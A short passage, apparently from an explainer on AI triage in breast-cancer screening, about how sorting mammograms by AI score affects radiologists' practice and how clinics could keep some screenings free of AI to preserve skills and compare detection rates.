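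The sorting also changes which images radiologists practise on. A radiologist who read only images with scores of 1–7 would see about one detectable cancer in 5,000 images, which was around a year's work for many of the trial's radiologists. With so few cancers, it would be hard to stay alert or to learn what an early one looks like. Clinics can avoid this by giving every radiologist a share of the high-scoring images, where one in 14 shows a cancer.

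They could also keep some sessions free of AI. If a clinic screened a randomly chosen tenth of its women with two readers and no AI scores, AI would reduce its readings by about 40% instead of 44%. Its radiologists would stay in practice at reading without AI, and the clinic could keep comparing how well they detect cancer with and without it.
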